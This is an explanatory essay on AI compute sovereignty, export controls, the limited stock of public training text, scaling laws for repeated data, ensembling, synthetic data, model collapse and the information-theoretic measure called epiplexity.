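Most countries neither design nor manufacture AI chips. Several governments have responded with programmes for "sovereign" compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels of sovereignty: how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the infrastructure is concentrated in a few regions, belongs to a handful of providers and runs almost entirely on one company's chips.

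*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins), divides countries by the chips they host. Countries in the "North" have chips suited to developing advanced models, while those in the "South" have chips more useful for running finished ones. Many countries have neither. Governments in the "North" can inspect or forbid training runs on their territory, while those in the "South" can regulate only how companies use AI there.

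Hosting a data centre gives a government limited power over it. The government can tax the data centre, demand records, cut off the electricity or seize the building. But a foreign owner chooses the customers and may stop maintaining the system, and the US government can prevent anyone from supplying new chips. If the world's compute triples each year, the share held by a country that can't buy more will fall to a ninth of its original level in two years.

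The November 2026 rule shows how these powers combine. Suppose a Singapore company runs a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and rents it to Alibaba, a Chinese company. The US government can now require a licence for this arrangement and deny future chips to a company that ignores the requirement, even though Malaysia has direct jurisdiction over the building and Singapore over the owner.

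National compute programmes mostly increase hosting and domestic access. India's AI Mission subsidises the use of about 38,000 chips by researchers and start-ups. If each chip counts as one H100, that is about 2 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, which is enough for research and models for Indian languages but not for competing at the frontier. The European Union plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from the 6 or 7 percent analysts reported for early 2025.

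American companies also sell packages meant to increase a country's AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give a country more control over its data and computing facilities, but often change how it depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence. Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly depend on Amazon's platform to store secrets, and Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* presents managing that dependence politically as one option. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments identify where they depend on others, use several suppliers and insist on standards that let them switch.

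The Gulf states have more to bargain with because they can offer cheap energy and abundant capital. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge data-centre campus, where the Emirati company G42 builds facilities that OpenAI and Oracle operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security eased export controls for the country in July 2026. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment to reassure the US government, which thus used access to chips to influence G42's choice of other suppliers. The region's dependence on secure shipping and energy also makes it vulnerable. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

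### Would diminishing returns weaken the lever?

If ten times as much compute improves a model only slightly, denying a country that compute does it little harm. *Scaling AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this possibility with the share of programming problems that a model solves. The share rose from about 65 to 75 percent when the training budget increased from $10 million to $100 million, and was projected to reach 80 percent at $1 billion and only 90 percent at $1 trillion. Users had already exceeded all of these figures by finding better ways to apply existing models. CSET suggested that governments might therefore need to reconsider how much compute matters relative to data and algorithms.

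Gains that diminish on a test can still matter a great deal in practice, however, because small differences on single problems can become large on longer work. Suppose a project has ten steps, each as hard as one of these problems, and a single failure ruins it. The chance of finishing is 0.65^10, or 1.3 percent, for the $10 million model and 5.6 percent for the $100 million model. It would be 35 percent for the $1 trillion model. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

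CSET also saw early signs that diminishing returns were slowing the growth of training runs. Spending on chips has since risen enormously, partly because companies need them for research and to serve users. The ingenuity CSET described is a more serious problem for export controls, because a country with few chips can adopt better methods as soon as it learns of them.

China will still need chips to use the resulting models widely. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If H100s run at 30 percent of their rated speed, serving a billion people 1,000 tokens a day each takes about 8,000 of them. If each person instead has AI agents that process a million tokens a day, it takes about 8 million, roughly four times the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025.

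## 2022 to 2026: how much text is left and how far it can be reused

Under the 20-to-1 rule, a developer with ten times as much compute needs about three times as much text. Factories can make more chips, but the supply of human writing grows slowly. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated when developers would have trained on all the useful public text. Others then tested how much more a model can learn by training on the same text repeatedly.

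### Counting public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text is on the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. Their 2024 revision put Google's index at about 250 billion pages (range 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). They used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages behind most open training datasets, to estimate that a typical page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. Multiplying these figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in each figure, the median was 510 trillion.

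As a check, they estimated from the user statistics of large platforms that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the years gave about 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treated as an upper bound because it includes private messages and posts that search engines can't reach.

Two adjustments turn the raw count into a usable stock. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could keep between 10 and 40 percent of web text, once they had removed duplicates, without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. With the middle of each range, the result is

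510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of text are available, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes reuse, so it represents only about 75 trillion tokens of distinct, good text.

The first version of the paper estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. That year, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The first version assumed that about half of a good dataset must come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could give better results, which raised the estimate fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on how well developers can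 filter and reuse it.

### When the text would run out

The datasets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest held 10 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Starting from 10 trillion, a dataset growing at this rate reaches 300 trillion after

ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

or in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute and also got a median of 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Large errors in the stock would hardly change the date. If there were 1,000 trillion tokens, they would last only 1.4 years longer.

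The compute needed to use the whole stock follows from the 20-to-1 rule. With N = D/20, the estimate C = 6ND becomes

C = 0.3 D² = 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)² = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

for a model with 15 trillion parameters. (Epoch AI's own figure of 5 × 10^28 corresponds to 400 trillion tokens.) That is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach this level about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or around the start of 2028. One pass over 75 trillion distinct tokens would take only 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 3.4 times Grok 4's compute. Without reuse, the largest runs would therefore already be close to the limit.

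Developers who train smaller models for longer, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock of text sooner. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule suggests, they would need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute and would run out about a year earlier.

Villalobos and colleagues considered other sources of text. Social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to competing companies. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, which the researchers dismissed as uneconomical. That sum looks more affordable beside the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected for the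 largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026, but text written at that pace would probably not be worth training on.

The 2024 estimate was still in use in late 2026, when *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) cited it as evidence that the supply of good text is finite and slow to grow.

### Closed websites and "peak data"

Website owners can shrink the stock of available text by refusing to let developers copy their pages. They usually do this in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may collect. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, reported in 2024 that within about a year owners had used robots.txt to close off some 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset. Among the most important and best-maintained sites in C4, the share was 28 percent.

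Website restrictions on crawling have little effect on the date when text runs out. Losing 28 percent of the whole stock would bring that date forward by less than five months if developers' use of text grows 2.4-fold a year. The restrictions may affect competition more. A company that copied the pages before they closed still has them, while a newcomer that respects the owners' wishes has to do without or pay for a licence. Robots.txt is also only a request, so the restrictions most disadvantage the developers who obey them.

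In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He predicted that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, and suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation while a model is answering might drive further progress.

Progress remained rapid. DeepSeek's R1, released weeks later, gained much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. Training runs also kept growing, as Grok 4 shows, but an increasing share of the compute went to post-training. Sutskever was therefore right that developers would look beyond pre-training. It is harder to tell whether the amount of text in the largest datasets has peaked, because most leading developers no longer disclose how much they use.

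### How many passes are worth making

The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed amount of text is to train a larger model, but this helps only up to a point. The corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implies that even an infinitely large model would only match a balanced run with about 7 times the text and 56 times the compute. Epoch AI similarly estimates that developers could gain at most the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute this way, which is less than three years of growth at recent rates.

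Developers can also repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to find out what repetition is worth. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, they estimated that the training has the same effect as one pass over

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

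fresh tokens. R* is a constant that they measured at about 15. The table applies the formula to different numbers of passes.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 U | 1.00 U |
| 2 | 1.97 U | 0.97 U |
| 4 | 3.72 U | 0.85 U |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 0.38 U |
| 64 | 15.8 U | 0.02 U |

Training four times on the same text is therefore nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model trained once on 178 billion. The formula also implies that repeating text, however many times, is worth at most 16 times the original text.

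To get the best result from a small dataset of 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 7,000 times as much compute as the one-pass optimum, with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data.

Their formula has a serious flaw, because it says that extra passes can never do harm. In some of their own runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat this overfitting as a separate penalty. The simplest version of their law is

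L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last term adds a penalty for memorising them. P measures how readily a given training method overfits. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of text. A more detailed version, in which each further repeat does more damage than the last, fitted the results better.

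The best number of passes is the point at which the benefit of one more equals the extra penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

1 + R = (βB · U^(1−β) / (P · N))^(1/(1+β))

If β is 0.366, as in the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a model ten times as large should make about 5.4 times fewer passes over its data. Min's experiments fit this well, even though they used a different dataset. When trained on a billion tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did best after 20 passes, and one about a tenth of the size did best after 112.

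Lovelace and colleagues compared their formula with that of Muennighoff and colleagues by training the model each gave for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while the Lovelace formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had the lower loss, 2.88 against 2.96. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference largely to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from the DeepMind experiments, which didn't fit their own training runs.

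These tests covered only models of up to a few billion parameters, and the runs used for fitting made at most 16 passes over the data. The case for about four passes is still strong, because both laws and the direct comparison support it for models that aren't too large for their data.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Methods that discourage memorisation are called regularisation. The most important here is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so the model retains only patterns that keep recurring. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut P by about 70 percent. By the formula above, this would make about 2.4 times as many passes worthwhile if nothing else changed. It also made training on fresh text slightly worse, so it is useful only when text is scarce.

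Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become if text were fixed and compute were free. They used 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models were consistently better:

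L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The loss can't fall below 3.43, however large the model.

To get below this limit, they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Separately trained models tend to pick up different patterns, so each can correct some of the others' errors. As the models grew in size and number, the loss approached 3.17. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

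The fivefold gain is a projection for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained consisted of five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and matched the effect of 3.75 times as much text. With 16 passes over the text per model, the number their general rule gives, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. This is about 11,000 times the compute the 20-to-1 rule would give for 200 million tokens. The gain was about the same at 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tested.

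An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much compute to run as a single model of the same size. Kim and colleagues largely solved this by distillation. They trained a single model of 300 million parameters on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

Q Labs, an AI research group, turned the same question into an open contest called Slowrun in February 2026. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and whoever gets the lowest loss on unseen text wins (Q Labs, 2026). In the unlimited category, they can use up to 64 H100 chips for a week. The first entry trained one model in 47 minutes on eight chips, for about $12. Three weeks later, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced that an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Besides using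 repetition, weight decay and ensembling, Q Labs distilled each model into the next and ran some of the network's layers several times for each token.

That record took about 44 hours on 16 chips, which would cost roughly $1,350 at the price of the first entry. By Q Labs' figures, it used about 8,800 times the compute of a standard single pass over the same text. Training the same standard model on ten times as much fresh text would have taken only ten times the compute of that pass, so the ensemble needed around 900 times as much compute to make up for having a tenth of the data.

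Q Labs' tenfold gain isn't directly comparable with the fivefold gain of Kim and colleagues, because Q Labs measured its gain against training that passes through the text only once. Kim and colleagues compared their ensembles with an ordinary method that already repeated the text as often as was useful, which is harder to beat.

Later results suggest that the easiest gains are over. In *q0*, a paper mostly from Q Labs, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during each training run and combined them, giving more weight to those that corrected the others' mistakes. After a total of 56 passes over the data, this method matched an ensemble trained for 256. But going from 256 to 960 passes raised the gain in data efficiency only from 12 to 12.9 times. The best result at 256 passes combined 128 saved models, all of which would have to run for every token.

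Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, had seemed better than ordinary models at learning from repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this advantage disappears with strong regularisation. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88, but with strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Hiding random words while training an ordinary model still helped, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

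### Can compute replace text at the frontier?

Researchers have tested reuse on far less text than leading developers have available. The table compares the largest amount of distinct text in each set of experiments with the 75 trillion tokens of good public text implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Experiments | Most distinct text reused | Good public text is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, four-pass test | 44 billion tokens | 1,700 times |
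| Lovelace and colleagues | 6 billion tokens | 12,500 times |
| Min | 3 billion tokens | 25,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.6 billion tokens | 47,000 times |
| Q Labs | 100 million tokens | 750,000 times |

The gains are largest on the smallest datasets. Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist as datasets grow, because the loss fell at a similar rate as datasets grew, with and without their methods. But they base this on four dataset sizes spanning a factor of eight, and Q Labs says it is an open question how its own methods behave at larger scale.

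Even if the gains persist, training would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Each model in the five-model ensemble had seven parameters per token of text. At that ratio, an ensemble for 75 trillion tokens would consist of five models with 525 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 passes would take about 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP, or 38,000 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would need more than six years from Grok 4 to reach that level. They may well find a method that needs less compute before then, but nobody has demonstrated one at anything like this scale.

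Time is another obstacle. Min found that repeated training works best when the computer adjusts the parameters after small batches of text, because the resulting randomness discourages memorisation. Small batches require many adjustments, which must be made one after another. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, but stressed that the figures were only illustrative. The best plan was 214 passes through the text, which would take 6,144 H100 chips 22.6 years.

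By the 6ND estimate, that run needs about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice as much as Grok 4. A leading lab could supply that much compute, but the run would take too long. Min estimated that splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make the run 3.75 times faster, but it would still take six years. Larger batches speed up training but lose part of the gain. Ensembles have an advantage here because a lab can train their members at the same time.

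Heavy reuse is much more practical for small collections. If the model grows in proportion to the text, compute grows with the square of the amount of text. A tenfold gain that costs $1,350 for 100 million tokens would then cost about $13.5 million for 10 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering a large web collection left roughly 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A small country could therefore afford to use these methods for its own language, but not to catch up with the leading labs in general.

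Kim and colleagues found something similar for specialised text when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on 73 billion. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the single model used older settings that the researchers had already improved on. Still, it suggests that a company with a few billion tokens of exclusive text and plenty of chips can get much more out of that text. Reuse may therefore make exclusive data more valuable to companies that also have compute, even though it makes text in general less scarce.

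All these gains are measured mainly by loss, which averages over every word. Going over a small collection repeatedly can help a model learn grammar and common facts better, but it can't teach the model a fact that the collection neither states nor implies.

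## 2023 to 2026: can computation create information to learn from?

Models can write far faster than people, so generated text could help make up for the shortage of human writing. Some programs have become better than any human at a task without using any human data. Classical information theory seems to rule out learning anything new from generated data, because a program's output can't contain information that wasn't in its input. In 2026 researchers proposed resolving this conflict by measuring information relative to a learner with limited compute.

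### The argument against synthetic data

Shannon entropy measures the information in a random source. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely a surprise.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object without using probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the object. One line of code can print "01" half a million times, so that string has a very low complexity. The shortest program that prints a record of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly close to a million bits long.

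Processing data adds little or nothing to either quantity. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X alone. Mutual information, I(W; X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Suppose eight candidates are equally likely to have won an election, so learning who won provides 3 bits of information. A text that narrows the field to two candidates provides 2 of those bits, and no summary of the text or reasoning about it can provide the third. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a program's output is at most that of the program and its input together, plus a small constant.

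The text a model generates can't contain more information about the world than the text it was trained on. Random sampling doesn't change this. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that randomness adds no information about the world unless it is correlated with the world.

The same paper points out that the inequality applies only to a closed process. If a developer runs the generated code and discards the programs that fail, or asks an expert to check the generated answers, information enters from outside. A pass-or-fail check adds at most one bit each time.

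### Prediction as compression

In information theory, a model's loss also measures how well the model can compress text. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress text, with short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. If the model gives a text the probability p, the compressed file takes up almost exactly log₂(1/p) bits. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits per token, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token. A token of ordinary text occupies about four bytes, or 32 bits, so Chinchilla could shrink a text to about 9 percent of its size.

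*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested large language models as compressors. The models competed with standard compression programs on text, and even on images and audio, which they had never trained on. This suggests that some patterns a model learns from text are useful for other kinds of data.

The 9 percent figure excludes the size of the model, which the recipient also needs to decompress the file. When Delétang and colleagues included it, using a larger model improved compression only up to a size that depended on the amount of data.

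### Model collapse

Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024 supported the pessimistic view of synthetic data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes how they trained a first model on real data, a second on the first model's output, and so on. Over the generations, the models lost information about the real data, which researchers call model collapse.

Sampling error is one reason information is lost when models train on other models' output. Suppose a word occurs in one document in 1,000. If the first model generates 1,000 documents with the right frequencies, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the word. A second model trained on those documents then never sees the word and is unlikely to pass it on. Under the data processing inequality, later generations can lose more information but can't recover what earlier ones lost.

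Developers don't normally throw away their real data, though. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. A very simple model shows why. Suppose that all a model does is estimate an average from n measurements with variance σ², and that it then generates n new measurements around its estimate for the next model. If the new measurements replace the old ones, the errors add up, and after m generations the estimate has a variance of

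m · σ²/n

If every generation keeps all the earlier measurements, the m-th batch shifts the estimate by only 1/m as much. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²) · σ²/n

which never exceeds 1.65 · σ²/n. After ten generations, the variance is 10 times its original value if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

In this example, accumulation prevents a collapse but still gives a worse estimate than the real measurements alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result for generative models, in which accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. But a review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" for anything from a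 slight decline to a model retaining nothing of the original data, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

In the accumulation experiments, researchers used the previous model's output without checking it. The results are therefore a warning about careless use of synthetic data, such as training on a web full of unlabelled AI text. They can't show what a developer could gain by generating data for a purpose and filtering it.

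### What AlphaZero learned from

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, is the best-known case of a program that learned from data it generated. It started with only the rules of chess, trained by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked where the information in its network came from. The network has tens of millions of parameters, but the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program can carry out the training. Running that program reproduces the network, so by Kolmogorov's measure the network contains hardly more information than the program.

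Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures give this strange answer because they assume an observer with unlimited compute. Such an observer could work out perfect chess play from the rules alone. A short program could examine every possible continuation and choose the best move, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. No real computer can finish the search, so AlphaZero's network gives its owners something they couldn't otherwise have had.

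Mathematics is similar. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* describes a program that tries every string of symbols and keeps those that the proof checker Lean accepts. Because this program is short, the set of theorems that Lean can check has low Kolmogorov complexity. But almost everything interesting in the set would take the program far too long to reach.

The data processing inequality is therefore correct, but it limits what a reasoner with unlimited computation could work out from the data. A real learner can extract only a small part of that, and more computation can help it extract more.

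### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the part of the data that a limited learner can use, which they call epiplexity. They begin with the two-part code, an established way to describe data. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second part is the data, compressed with those probabilities. On average, the total length in bits is

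|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program. Making the program longer is worthwhile only if this shortens the second part by more. Take a million tosses of the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. A program that assumes a fair coin leaves a million bits of data. A program with the right probability may be a few dozen bits longer, but it leaves only about 469,000.

The next step is to allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Let P* be the allowed program with the shortest total. Epiplexity, S, is the length of this program, and time-bounded entropy, H, is the length of the compressed data:

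S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S is the structure that a learner can find and use with a given amount of compute, and H is everything that looks like noise to that learner.

The time limit makes a large difference for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, since an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that for learners with a realistic time limit, H is close to a million bits and S is close to zero. An efficient program that predicted the string noticeably better than chance could also be used to distinguish it from coin tosses, which the definition rules out. The best model is therefore the trivial one, which gives every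 string the same probability.

By this measure, the generator has created almost a million bits of information, all of it noise. The theoretical guarantees about structure are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues proved that S can grow without limit as datasets get larger, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe. But the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, far slower than they estimate for natural data. The claim that computation can create a lot of useful structure therefore depends mainly on experiments.

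### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidates. They can't simply count the bits in a network's parameters, because a large network trained on little data has far more parameters than it needs. Instead, they look at how the loss falls during training:

S ≈ Σ (loss on token i when the model first sees it − loss on token i for the finished model)

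The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model trains on 3 billion tokens, with an average loss of 4 bits per token on the first billion, 3.3 on the second and 3.1 on the third, and the finished model has a loss of 3 bits per token on all of them. The estimate is (1 + 0.3 + 0.1) × 10^9 = 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes. Pure noise gives an estimate of zero because the loss never falls. Repeated "01" gives a tiny estimate because the loss falls almost at once.

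Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. They also use a stricter one, in which they retrain the model on samples from a teacher model and count the bits needed to specify those samples. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but mostly ranks datasets in the same order. *Requential Coding* (2026), the paper on the stricter method, notes that this method also counts information the model later forgets. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) gave the simpler method a firmer basis by proving that the area under the curve is an upper bound on one kind of description length for the trained parameters.

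### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a simple program that can produce complicated patterns. In the type that Finzi and colleagues used, a row of cells contains zeros and ones, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. The researchers compared three of them by training models to look at a row of 64 cells and predict what it would be 48 steps later.

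| Rule | Pattern it produces | Loss during training | Noise (H) | Structure (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and repeating | Soon reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Irregular, with recognisable moving shapes | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three cases used equally short programs and the same amount of compute to generate data, but only rule 54 produced much to learn. A developer therefore can't create useful data just by using compute. Finzi and colleagues advise choosing processes that are hard to reverse, because a simple and efficient inverse limits how much new information a process can create. That isn't enough by itself, since rule 30 is also thought to be hard to reverse and it produced little to learn.

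In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. To predict the result, the model had to work out what the hidden cells contained. The compute this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and S grew too. The program that generated the data never had to solve this problem. They compare this to a murder mystery, an example they take from Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to solve the case. A model trained on human writing might therefore have to learn skills that the writers didn't use.

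More compute doesn't always reveal more structure. When Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the intermediate rows for rule 54, S rose with compute at first, then dropped sharply. Above a certain amount of compute, the best model could apparently simulate the rule step by step, so it no longer had to learn the moving shapes. They expect this to be unusual for natural data, where a full simulation isn't feasible.

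What a model learns from such artificial patterns can carry over to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models first on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata whose rules were neural networks, and then on ordinary text. This improved language modelling by up to 6 percent and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text. These are the best results rather than averages, but they suggest that computation can create something worth learning.

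### Chess and pictures

According to Shannon's theory, the order in which one learns two things doesn't affect the total information:

H(X) + H(Y given X) = H(Y) + H(X given Y)

Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of online chess games. One group of models saw the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other group saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. With enough compute, the second order gave higher values of both H and S, meaning that the games were harder to predict but the models learned more from them.

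The researchers then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were about equally accurate on chess puzzles, but the model whose original training data put the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Rearranging the data thus improved one skill without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

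They also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, treating every character or pixel as a token. With a budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOP, text had the most structure and the pictures had the least. The pictures contained the most information overall, but more than 99 percent of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. The greater structure in text may help explain why training on it gives models such a wide range of abilities, though three datasets are too few to confirm this.

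### How much a fixed dataset can teach

Scaling laws make it possible to estimate how much structure a dataset would reveal with unlimited compute. If the model is infinitely large, the law of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to a loss of E + (D₀/u)^β after u tokens, where D₀ and β are constants that depend on the data. By the end of a dataset of D tokens, the loss has fallen to E + (D₀/D)^β. The area between the curve and this final level is

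S∞ = ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du

The first term integrates to D₀^β · D^(1−β)/(1 − β) and the second to D₀^β · D^(1−β). Subtracting the second from the first gives

S∞ = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

The table applies this formula to a trillion tokens of several kinds of data, using the constants that Finzi and colleagues list. Their constants for text come from the original version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law, so the second row repeats the calculation with the corrected version.

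| A trillion tokens of | β | Structure (S∞) | Share of all information | Effect of doubling the data on S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original constants | 0.285 | 11 gigabytes | 3.3% | 1.64 times |
| Text, corrected constants | 0.366 | 9 gigabytes | 2.5% | 1.55 times |
| Pictures of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 0.6 gigabytes | 0.15% | 1.52 times |
| Pictures as 32 × 32 codes for patches | 0.560 | 1.7 gigabytes | 0.3% | 1.36 times |
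| Video as codes for patches | 0.718 | 0.9 gigabytes | 0.4% | 1.22 times |

Doubling the data multiplies S∞ by 2^(1−β). For text, β is between 0.28 and 0.37, so S∞ grows by a factor of 1.55 to 1.65, however much compute the developer uses. Ten times as much text contains about four to five times as much structure.

Compute has a large effect on S only while compute is scarce. For a developer with more text than it has the compute to use, Finzi and colleagues estimate that S grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.19. Ten times as much compute multiplies S by about 1.55, roughly the same as doubling the text when compute is unlimited. As compute grows further, S approaches S∞ and stops rising. At that point, a developer can learn more only by finding or generating more data, or by using its data better.

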